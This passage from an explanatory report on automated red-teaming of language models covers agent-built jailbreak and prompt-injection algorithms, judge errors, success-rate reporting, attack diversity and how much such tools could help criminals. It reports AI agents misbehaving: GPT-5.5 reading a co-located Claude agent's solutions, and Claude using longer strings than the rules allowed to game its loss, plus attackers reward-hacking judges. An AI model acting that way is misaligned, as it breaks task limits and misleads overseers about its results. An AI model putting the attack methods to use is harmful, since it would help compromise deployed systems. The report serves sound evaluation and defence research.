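### What happened with fewer earlier methods

Panfilov and colleagues also tested how much the library of published methods mattered. They gave the agent only GCG, let it use the internet, and compared the lowest loss it reached on Qwen-2.5-7B.

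| Agent | All 33 methods | GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Both agents did much worse. Opus still made some progress, judging by the strongest published method, which has a loss of 3.78 before tuning and 1.70 after. Opus found another published method online and downloaded a second model that the method needs. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. It also noticed that a Claude agent was running on the same computers, read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from before GPT-5.5 noticed the other agent.

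The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the agents with the full library also started from the strongest method instead of from GCG. But Yuan and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the better of AgenticRed's two starting systems. The search stopped improving after the second generation, even though GPT-5 still had the same tools for querying the target and the judge.

The two experiments show the value of other people's methods, but not of the agent's own earlier successes and failures, because neither removed its memory of its own attempts. Both also started from existing examples, so they can't show what an agent would design without any.

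### Recombination and invention

Most of what these systems produced combines published methods, which is useful but isn't a new kind of attack. Panfilov and colleagues traced the history of their agent's algorithms and found mainly mergers of existing methods, followed by long series of small adjustments to their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get the search moving again when it got stuck. The researchers report no fundamental novelty, and two different agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, ended up with the same basic idea.

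Yuan and colleagues claim that AgenticRed produces "emergent red-teaming strategies" that go beyond recombining the archive. But they trace several of those strategies to earlier papers, which were probably in GPT-5's training data. Over ten generations, every new system used both attack templates and a genetic algorithm, a lack of variety that the researchers call mode collapse.

AutoRISE's Standard run got 90% of its successes from three of the nine techniques it started with, so its 17-point lead is weak evidence that the agent can invent new ones. The Frontier run is better evidence, because the starting techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time and the agent added two that produced 97% of the run's successes. One disguises requests in a cipher and the other puts many examples before them. But the starting set already included simpler encodings and planted examples, and the agent's instructions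 suggested using both.

Combining known methods can still defeat a defence that holds against each method separately. In the Claudini experiments, an automatic search over settings ran 2,500 trials, 100 for each of 25 published methods, and did worse than the agent did with about 100 versions. Changing a method's structure evidently produced improvements that better settings could not. Panfilov and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because the agent could test only complete algorithms, not half-formed ideas. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a finer-grained search produces more invention.

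The agent in *RedEvoAgent* (2026) revises a written guide to existing attack tools, which falls between revising prompts and revising code. Its results, too, depend on how strong and varied those tools are.

### Overfitting to the scoring program

An agent that tries a hundred versions of an attack will find some that score well for the wrong reasons, the simplest of which is luck. Suppose each version would reach half of all goals in the long run, and the agent tests each on 50 goals. The luckiest will reach about 34 of them, or 68%, without being any better than the rest. On new goals, it would reach about 50%.

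A version of the attack method can also work well on the requests used to develop it but poorly on new ones. In the GPT-OSS-Safeguard experiment, the best published method had a loss of 0.02 on the one development request, compared with 0.13 for the agent's best version (lower is better). On the 40 new requests, the published method had a loss of 0.91 and the agent's version had 0.23, so choosing by the development request alone would have picked the worse method.

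Finally, the agent can exploit the test's rules. Late in one run, after running out of real improvements, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and starting each search from the best string of the previous one. Its practice loss fell sharply, but the changes didn't help on new requests.

Testing on new cases doesn't catch every trick of this kind. The input had room for the target text, so GPT-5.5's attack started its search from that text. This shortcut works for any random string, so the attack also had the lowest loss of all on new strings (0.04). The algorithm had not really improved, but this showed only on a different task, attacking Meta-SecAlign, where it did worse than the best tuned published method.

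Results should also be checked with a second judge, since an agent may learn what a particular judge accepts. AgenticRed achieved 96% of goals on Llama-2-7B, but a second judge gave its results an average of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures aren't equivalent, but many of the successes were probably partial. AutoDAN-Turbo scored 0.12 with the second judge, so AgenticRed's lead wasn't just due to the choice of the first judge.

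Held-out cases also become a less reliable measure when researchers use them to choose the best version. The 75% and 80% on GPT-OSS-Safeguard come from the version in each run that did best on the 40 test requests, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. Measuring them would take another set of requests, not used to choose the version. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 11 to 13 requests over the best published method, especially in two separate runs.

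## Judging attacks and counting distinct failures

Like coding agents that exploit a scoring program, any attacker that uses a judge's verdicts to choose its next attack will tend towards replies that the judge wrongly accepts, because the judge scores a false success as highly as a real one. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, points out that it can happen both during training and afterwards, when a model's weights are fixed but the model still adapts to feedback. PAIR and strategy libraries are therefore at risk as well as GPT-Red.

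### How false successes add up

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 101 goals, and 10 of the 1,010 attempts succeed. The judge labels all ten successes correctly but also labels 2% of the 1,000 failures as successes, which adds 20 false ones. Two thirds of the 30 reported successes are then wrong, and the success rate per attempt appears to be 3.0% instead of 1.0%.

The error is larger when the tester counts goals reached. A goal with ten failed attempts has an 18% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.98^10). If the ten real successes cover four goals, the judge will report about 22 goals reached.

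Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it accepts, then on average

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A tester who knows both error rates can solve this for α, but when successes are rare the answer depends heavily on FPR. In the example, the true FPR of 2% gives the correct rate of 1.0%. Estimating the FPR at 1% would give 2.0%, and estimating it at 3% would give a rate slightly below zero. It is easier to have a person read the 30 flagged replies, along with a random sample of the others to look for missed successes.

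An adaptive attacker can also raise the judge's false-positive rate. Suppose the judge is a language model that doesn't know the PIN, and it accepts 40% of replies in which the chatbot invents a number, compared with 2% of other failed replies. The attacker notices that role-play, which leads the chatbot to invent numbers, often "works" and uses it in half of the 1,000 failed attempts. The judge now reports 500 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.40 = 210 false successes. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary replies is a poor guide to the rate for this attacker, so testers need to measure it on replies to the attack they are running.

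Using one judge to guide the attacker and another to count the successes helps only if the two make different mistakes. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment, they had a separate scoring model pick the best reply before the judge evaluated it. Success rates were only modestly lower than when the judge picked the reply itself. That could mean the judge made few exploitable errors, but the judge and the scoring model had the same kind of training and may have shared their errors.

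### How much depends on the judge

Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across 50 requests and three target models, its success rate was 96.0% according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model with written scoring criteria. It scored highest of eight attacks under the first two judges and lowest under the third. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

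No judge was always the strictest. The classifier gave DeepInception, the science-fiction template, a success rate of 0%, while the language model gave it 37.3%. The researchers did not label every reply by hand, so except for the translations, these figures show that the judges disagreed but not which one was right.

Using the same judge for every target doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's errors can differ between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two targets both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured success rates are still 60% for one target and 46% for the other, because the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first target, but 76% and 16% on the second. Other researchers found a similar problem in practice. Their judges often mistook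 one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

Using several judges can reduce such errors. If three judges each wrongly accept 2% of failures, and their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong about the same reply about once in 1,000 failures. Judges trained on similar data probably share some mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller.

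*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) measured how often three judges disagreed. The pilot had 15 conversations, one for each combination of five goals and three target models, so its success rates are weak evidence about the targets. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 served as both targets and judges. Each judge scored every reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and an attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave it 4 or more.

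Four attacks succeeded, three of them on the first turn, and the judges agreed unanimously on all four. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the success rate but could matter to an attacker that treats a rise from 1 to 2 as progress. Owiredu-Ashley reports that single judges would have made errors in several other turns, but gives no count and describes no human check of the scores. The pilot therefore measures the judges' consistency but not their accuracy. The judges also saw only the latest reply, so they could miss a chatbot that reveals its PIN one digit at a time.

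### Attackers that stop attacking

A target can also look safe because the attacker has stopped attacking. Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacker, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, on single adversarial messages. In early 30-turn runs, it began to drop its goal after about turn 15 and copy the target's friendly tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights.

Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the attacker followed the style of the growing conversation, most of which was polite and helpful. In the pilot, a limit of ten turns and an instruction to keep to the goal reduced the problem. The attacker still refused to write a message in three of about 41 turns, all in conversations with Gemini, which probably made little difference to Gemini's result. Refusals were far more common before this training, when GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

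If an attacker stops pursuing its goal after turn 15 of a 30-turn conversation, the last 15 turns don't test the target. A report that counts them as resisted attacks overstates the target's safety. Testers can find such turns by having a person or a second model rate whether each message still pursues the goal. The judge's score alone isn't enough to identify them, because a harmless reply gets a low score whether or not the message was an attack.

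### Successes that shouldn't count

Even a judge that applies its rule correctly can record a meaningless success, for instance when the goal isn't really forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Without any jailbreak, the 160 requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the target. When plain requests succeed that often, testers should check the goals and the judge before concluding that the target is unsafe.

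Ambiguous rules cause similar errors, as when OpenAI's judging program counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Running the judge on ordinary conversations without attacks will expose some of these rules. To find the rest, a person has to read the rule alongside an example of each new kind of success.

Testers should also reject attacks that no outsider could carry out, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-Red. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built TRACE) lets its attacker add text only to material that an agent retrieves. The attacker may not change the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, the agent's weights or the software the agent runs in. A program can enforce such limits by comparing the attacked input with the original and rejecting any change outside the permitted field. But the program can't determine whether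 an outsider would have known enough to write the text, so testers should also report what the attacker could see.

For agents, the judge should check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attack on AgentDojo succeeds only if the simulated environment has changed as the attacker wanted. For an attack to succeed in diverting a bank transfer, the agent must use the right tool and enter the right recipient and amount, not just announce the transfer.

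### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and estimate it well. Comparing rates that estimate different kinds of quantity is like comparing the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on an old one.

They found such a comparison in a well-known paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies how randomly the target picks its words. The paper reported that the attack succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But it counted the best of 392 replies to each request for Generation Exploitation and only one reply for GCG. GCG had produced 500 candidate strings for each request, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of them.

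Repeating the plain request is a strong baseline, as Nguyen and colleagues also found. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of the 160 requests 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had reached 88%. The five-point gap is approximate because the judges weren't identical. Many of the 160 requests also weren't clearly harmful.

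Recording only whether any attack succeeded can also hide large differences between models. NIST describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. They found at least one successful attack against every model, but the number of successes differed sharply.

Yin and colleagues report success both per goal and per attempt for their attacker, PISmith. PISmith and the earlier RL-Hammer both learn by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that is slow to start when nearly every attempt fails. RL-Hammer addresses this by training on an undefended model at the same time. PISmith encourages more random wording while successes are rare and gives each success extra weight, which shrinks as successes become more common. PISmith succeeded on 87% of attempts with both techniques, 9% without the extra randomness, and 57% without the extra weight.

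The table gives results for ten attempts at each goal. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a small model trained to resist prompt injection, and its figures are averages over 13 benchmarks. The last column shows how many goals ten independent attempts at each would reach if all goals were equally hard.

| Attacker and target | Per attempt | Per goal | Per goal if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith, Meta-SecAlign-8B | 87% | 100% | 100% |
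| RL-Hammer, Meta-SecAlign-8B | 48% | 70% | 99.9% |
| PISmith, GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo | 24% | 38% | 94% |

RL-Hammer succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, but every attempt failed on 30% of the goals. It achieved 98% of the goals on one benchmark and only 4% on another. Some goals may have been much harder than others, or its ten attacks on each goal may have been nearly identical. In either case, ten more attempts of the same kind would probably add little. Inferring this requires both the success rate per attempt and the share of goals achieved.

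Mixing the two rates distorts comparisons. The InjecAgent figures that Wang and colleagues borrowed for PAIR and TAP are based on one final attack per goal, while PIMiner had up to ten tries.

Measured success also depends on the attack generator's training. When Yin and colleagues retrained PISmith on both the original tasks and a second set, its success on AgentDojo against GPT-5-nano rose to 52% per attempt and 75% per goal. The target had not changed, so the earlier, lower figures reflected PISmith's limited training as much as GPT-5-nano's resistance.

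### More attacks without a safer model

Developers often train a target model on the attacks that a generator finds. He et al. used PISmith and RL-Hammer to test whether a generator that finds more working attacks produces a safer model.

Each attacker ran for 250 training steps against Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 560 simulated cases where an agent works on a user's task and the attacker tries to make it do something else. Against Qwen, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. PISmith also succeeded at least once in about twice as many cases, 68.75% compared with 33.39%. Against Llama, the totals were close, at 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

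The researchers then retrained each target on each collection in two ways. Fine-tuning taught the target to take the same steps with an injection present as it had taken without one. Reinforcement learning let the target choose its own steps and rewarded it for finishing the user's task without following the injection.

Finally, they attacked the retrained targets in 40 new cases, using ChatInject (a fixed set of injections), TAP and a genetic search. TAP and the genetic search had about 250 tries per case. The table gives the number of cases in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the target. The last column is for a third attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which the researchers designed themselves.

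| Target and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In three of the four setups, training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the less resistant model. Only the gap of 19 to 11 is large, and with 40 cases even that could be partly luck. The results undermine the assumption that more working attacks make a safer model, but they don't establish that PISmith's attacks are worse training data.

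Fine-tuning looks better than reinforcement learning in this table partly because it made the target models worse at ordinary tasks. Llama finished 40.2% of these tasks before retraining, but only 15.5% after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16.5% after fine-tuning on PISmith's. An agent that rarely finishes tasks is also harder to hijack, so a test of a defence should include ordinary tasks.

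### Counting techniques instead of attacks

He et al. suspect that PISmith reused the same few techniques in new cases. If 5,000 attacks all rely on the claim that the user's task is already complete, training on them may fix only one weakness.

Measures based on wording don't detect this well. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks that shared few words with earlier ones or had embeddings far from theirs. According to He and colleagues, the attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters, rephrasing, or adding irrelevant text in front of the same technique. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* therefore reports diversity of attack style separately from overall diversity. In its tests, instructing an attacker to vary its attacks over several steps didn't help, but training it with a reward for variety did.

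Another approach is to sort attacks into categories. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a system called ASPIRE that counts unique combinations of consequence, method and environment. For example, three consequences, four methods and two environments give 24 possible combinations, and 500 successful attacks might fall into only three of them. The count depends on how fine the categories are.

PIPETTE-Red derives its categories from the attacks themselves.

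1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it diverts the target, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A program turns the explanations into embeddings and looks for a small set of basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce them. It minimises ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁, where the columns of X are the explanations, those of D are the techniques, and Γ contains the weights that combine them. The second term keeps most weights at zero, so each explanation uses only a few techniques.
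3. For each new attack, another language model reads the most relevant known techniques and rates how completely they explain it. The program converts the rating into a score E from 0 to 1.
4. The attacker earns its usual reward for success plus a bonus based on success × (1 − E), where success is 1 or 0.

If an attacker gets the PIN by rewording the claim to be IT staff, E might be 0.9 and the bonus 0.1. A successful attack with a new technique might have an E of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.8. A failed attack gets no bonus, so the attacker isn't rewarded for strange but useless text. The program regularly rebuilds the set of techniques and keeps the old ones, so the bonus for a new technique soon disappears and the attacker can't earn it again by returning to an old one.

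He and colleagues also used E to measure how well each attacker's growing collection explained the ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising early, although PISmith kept finding new attacks. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, and its attacks produced the most resistant model in all four setups.

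PIPETTE-Red also had the largest collections, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so variety may not explain its whole advantage. A model rates the attacks, and the researchers haven't checked its ratings against human ones. An attacker might learn to exploit that model, as it can any judge. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every component added to a reward gives the model being trained something new to exploit.

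The results may not extend to the strongest models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that PISmith and RL-Hammer found no successful attacks on frontier models, and an attacker with no successes can't earn a bonus for new ones. He and colleagues tested their full system, which also includes its own method of retraining the target, on the larger GPT-OSS-20B. The genetic search hijacked the original model in 37 of 40 cases and the retrained model in 4. A small 4-billion-parameter model wrote those attacks, so a stronger attacker might do better.

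Several techniques can exploit the same weakness, so even an accurate count of techniques doesn't give the number of weaknesses. Testers could check this more directly by retraining the target to resist one technique at a time and seeing which others stop working. If training against false claims to be IT staff also stops false claims to be an auditor, the two techniques probably exploit the same weakness. This would be expensive for a large model, but testers could start with the most common techniques.

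### What a report should state

The table shows what a tester could report for the example with 1,010 attempts. The entries from human checks onward are invented to fit that example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Budget | 101 goals, ten attempts each, one turn per attempt; tokens used by every model; cost of any training or library |
| Judge | Model, version and scoring rule; error rates for this target and attack; whether the attacker saw the verdicts |
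| Human checks | Read all 30 flagged replies and confirmed 10; read 200 of the other 980 and found no missed successes |
| Success per goal | 4 of 101 |
| Success per attempt | 10 of 1,010 |
| Time to first success | Attempts 2, 3, 3 and 7 on the four goals reached |
| Distinct techniques | 2, according to two people who grouped the attacks separately |
| Held-out targets | 1 of the 2 techniques worked on a model the attacker had not practised on |

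Measures of time to first success should include goals the attacker never reached, as STING's does. Otherwise, an attacker that reaches only the easiest goals will look fast. For held-out targets, testers should report whether they replayed the old attacks unchanged or let the attacker adapt them, because replaying tests only how well those attacks transfer, not how well the attacker adapts to a new target.

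In the example, the human check of 200 unflagged replies found no missed successes. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still consistent with up to about 13 missed successes among all 980, more than the ten the tester confirmed. Reading more of the unflagged replies would narrow that range.

Testers should also save the result of every attempt, with the settings and the judge's verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. With complete records, someone else can later apply a better judge or recalculate the success rate for a smaller budget.

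## How much these tools could help a real attacker

A tester who saves every attempt accumulates working attacks that a criminal could also use. How much these attacks would help depends on the criminal's other resources and which model they want to attack.

### Four things a criminal could use

Suppose someone wants the PIN from the staff chatbot and can get one product of attack research: a published method, the code that runs it, the weights of a trained attacker model, or a collection of attacks that have already worked. The table shows what that person would still need in each case.

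| Already has | Skill | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | Programming, or directing a coding agent; writing good instructions for the attacker | Calls to the attacker, judge and target | The target, and an attacking model that won't refuse |
| Code | Installing it and adapting it to the target | The same calls | The same |
| Trained attacker | Running a model and stating a goal | Hardware for the attacker, calls to the target | The target |
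| Successful attacks | Almost none if the target hasn't changed | Almost none | The same version of the target |

For an indirect injection, the person also needs a way to put text where the target will read it.

Published jailbreak methods tend to work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) found this pattern in a new test of 11 methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Some small models resisted better than large ones, but often only because they couldn't follow the attacks' complicated instructions and gave useless answers.

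Having the code saves an attacker the work of rebuilding a method, and running it can cost little, at under 30 cents per success for AutoRISE. But when Gautam and colleagues took a program that AutoRISE had developed on four older models and ran it on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, it had no successes in the first four cycles. A filter blocked about 35% of its prompts before they reached the models. The coding agent eventually raised the success rate to between 10% and 17% over 150 cycles, so the code was useful mainly to someone who also had an agent to rework it. Other programs have worked better on newer models. AgenticRed's, developed on a model from 2023, reached 88% of goals on GPT-5.2.

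A trained attack model could save a criminal the most work, because someone else has already trained it. OpenAI designed GPT-Red so that its staff could use it on new targets and in new software without retraining it, and they can steer it with a few examples or general advice. A criminal with a stolen copy could do the same. A narrower attack model such as PISmith would be less useful to a criminal, since it needs retraining for each target.

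Reusing a collection of successful attacks takes the least skill, but the attacks may work only on the models they were written for. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), human-written jailbreaks succeeded on up to 100% of goals on Qwen3-8B but as few as 8% on the larger gpt-oss-120B, where the paper's own adaptive attacker got fully successful jailbreaks on 72%. When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other GPT models, they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. A criminal could still give old attacks to a new automated attacker as examples, which is how PIMiner's library helped a weaker model.

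### Ordinary reasoning models as attackers

A criminal may not need any of these things if an ordinary commercial model can attack well enough. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested this in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*. They used four reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

The researchers gave each attacker one of 70 harmful requests, with advice on how to run the conversation, respond to refusals and persuade the target. The attacker then talked to the target for ten turns without human help. Across nine targets, this produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant harmful instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

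The study's best-known result is a success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any reply in its 36 conversations (four attackers times nine targets) got the top score, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that one attack works or the success rate against a typical target. If each conversation had an independent 9.4% chance of success, 36 conversations would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. The real chances varied widely, and some were surely higher than 9.4%.

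The table breaks the result down for the attackers and seven of the targets. An attacker gets credit for a request if it succeeded against any target, and a target fails on a request if any attacker succeeded.

| Model | Role | Requests with a top score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90.00% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 12.86% |
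| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2.86% |

Four attackers got Claude 4 Sonnet to fail on only two requests. Qwen3 235B was a poor attacker, mostly because it kept telling the target its tactics. It also sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

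In one of two control experiments, Hagendorff and colleagues sent each request directly to the targets in a single message. The plain requests rarely worked. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, with top harm scores on three of 70 requests (4.28%). But each of the four attackers sent ten messages per request, and the extra tries may explain some of their higher success rate.

In the other control, the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, with the same instructions. On a random subset of the requests, only four of the 900 replies it drew got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate. One model is weak evidence for that, especially since DeepSeek-V3 drew replies with a higher average score (0.885) than Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, did in the main test (0.55).

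The researchers also claim that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. The low cost is plausible, since the attacking models needed no extra training and only ten turns per conversation. The claim about non-experts is harder to accept, because the models seemed unable to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The full instructions came from extensive testing, and the models mostly used the persuasive strategies listed there. Much of the skill therefore came from the researchers. A non-expert with a copy of the instructions could probably repeat the attacks, but the researchers have not published the instructions.

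A simple defence worked well against DeepSeek-R1. The researchers added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had moved towards harm. With the reminder in place, only five of 900 attack messages led to a top score. The researchers did not test whether the reminder made the target less helpful, or whether an attacker could learn to get around it.

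### Results on newer models

All the models in that experiment date from 2024 or 2025. The closest results on newer models come from different attacks and judges, so they can't show how much resistance has changed since then.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on three recent Claude models. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judges, all from different companies, confirmed it. Tree search, the approach TAP introduced in 2023, was the strongest type of attack. It succeeded on 8.8% of goals against Fable 5.1, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. A published method can evidently stay useful for years, although its success rate in this study was low.

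An attacker with a particular aim could exploit weaknesses that don't show up in the averages. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of goals involving psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical requests, such as those about ransomware, where both Fable models almost never failed. Fable 5.1 also did worse than the earlier Fable 5 in the tree-search test, so newer models aren't always safer.

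Specially trained attackers do better than these figures suggest. SEMA-Auto, for example, reached more than a third of its goals on GPT-6 Astra after training directly against that model. Strong models can also fail with little effort from the attacker. In Owiredu-Ashley's small pilot, Opus 4.6 failed in two of five conversations, both times in response to the first message.

### Whether a system like GPT-Red is hard to reproduce

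OpenAI has published a detailed description of how it trained GPT-Red but keeps the model internal. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, says in The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do".

His claim is plausible if it means building something as strong and general as GPT-Red. OpenAI could start from GPT-5.5, whose weights outsiders don't have, and already had the computing power, training tasks and defenders it needed. It had also spent six months training weaker versions first. Someone who reads the paper gets the algorithm but none of these resources.

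Hagendorff and colleagues' results can still be right, because their attackers faced much easier targets. Most of their successes came against models that were weakly defended even by 2025 standards. Similarly, in OpenAI's data-leak test, an ordinary GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red only on the easier scenarios. Another difference is that Hagendorff and colleagues tested jailbreaks, while GPT-Red's best results are for prompt injections, where the attacker often can't hold a conversation with the target.

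However, a criminal doesn't need to reproduce GPT-Red, which OpenAI designed to work in many settings and produce varied training data. A criminal may need only one attack that works on one product. PISmith and SEMA-Auto show that researchers can train narrower attackers for particular targets. The cost depends heavily on the target, and PISmith failed against frontier models. Training against a commercial model also takes many suspicious calls, which the provider may notice and block.

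### The gap between attacker and target

If this account is right, an ordinary model should do well against less capable targets and poorly against more capable ones. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't distort the results. Each attacker then used up to four methods, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on 50 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 tries per goal. For each pair, they kept the result of the best method.

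They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. For the median trend across targets, the predicted share of goals reached, A, follows

logit(A) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

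Suppose the target scores 80% on MMLU-Pro. An attacker that scores 60% has a gap of −0.98, and the formula predicts that it will reach about 8% of goals. An attacker that also scores 80% should reach about 31%, and one that scores 90% about 65%. A target can therefore become easier to attack when someone releases a better model that criminals can use, even if the target itself hasn't changed. The predictions for the two stronger attackers are extrapolations, since the study included targets this capable but its strongest attacker scored only about 62%.

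The formula fitted most models well. A curve based on the Qwen2.5 family also predicted attack success against newer commercial reasoning models that the researchers had not used to fit it. But four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their capabilities predicted, so the researchers left them out of the median trend. The researchers suspect that unusually heavy safety training explains this resistance.

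Hagendorff and colleagues' results also show that capability alone doesn't explain how well a model resists attacks. Llama 3.1 70B is generally less capable than DeepSeek-V3, but its defenses failed on about a third as many requests. Qwen3 235B was a poor attacker despite being capable. An ordinary model may therefore be enough to attack a weakly defended target, which isn't always a less capable one.

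The formula also doesn't cover attackers with special training, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, cites trained attackers with a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. A small model trained in one skill can be a better attacker than you would predict from its general test scores. Based on earlier studies, Panfilov and colleagues expected such attackers to transfer poorly to newer targets. But GPT-Red, which appeared a year later, worked on models and scenarios outside its training, so attackers with much larger training budgets may not have this limit.

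In tests of PAIR with different judges, the choice of judge made almost no difference to whether any of the 25 tries reached the goal. A better judge helped only in picking the best attack. A criminal could therefore use a cheap judge during the search and read the replies afterwards to pick the best attack.

### What a successful attack is worth

A jailbreak helps a criminal only if the model's answer is correct and hard to get elsewhere. Hagendorff and colleagues could not check whether most of the harmful instructions they obtained would work. A complicated jailbreak can also make the target model worse at the task, which researchers call the jailbreak tax.

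In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured at Anthropic how much performance models lose when jailbroken, using 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Performance fell more on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning than on tasks that mostly needed recall. The strongest known jailbreak against deployed safety filters barely reduced performance. More capable models seem harder to jailbreak on average, but an attacker who succeeds gets more useful help from them.

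Criminals can also misuse a model without breaking its safeguards. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks between two models. A capable model with strong safeguards did the difficult but harmless part without producing anything its developer had forbidden, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards did the easy but harmful part.

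In one test, models had to write code with a deliberate security flaw in 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 42.7% of cases. Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama alone succeeded in 2.0%, or 3.3% when the task was split and it did both parts. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the models rather than from splitting the task. Other pairs gained less. For example, Mistral 7B, another small model, succeeded in 24.3% of cases alone and 49.7% with Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, and no security experts checked them.

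These models are now old, so the percentages don't describe the current risk. The experiment still shows why a low jailbreak rate doesn't rule out misuse. A criminal may not need an attack generator if splitting the task works, and may not need the better-defended model either if a freely available one can do the whole task.

### Evidence of criminal use

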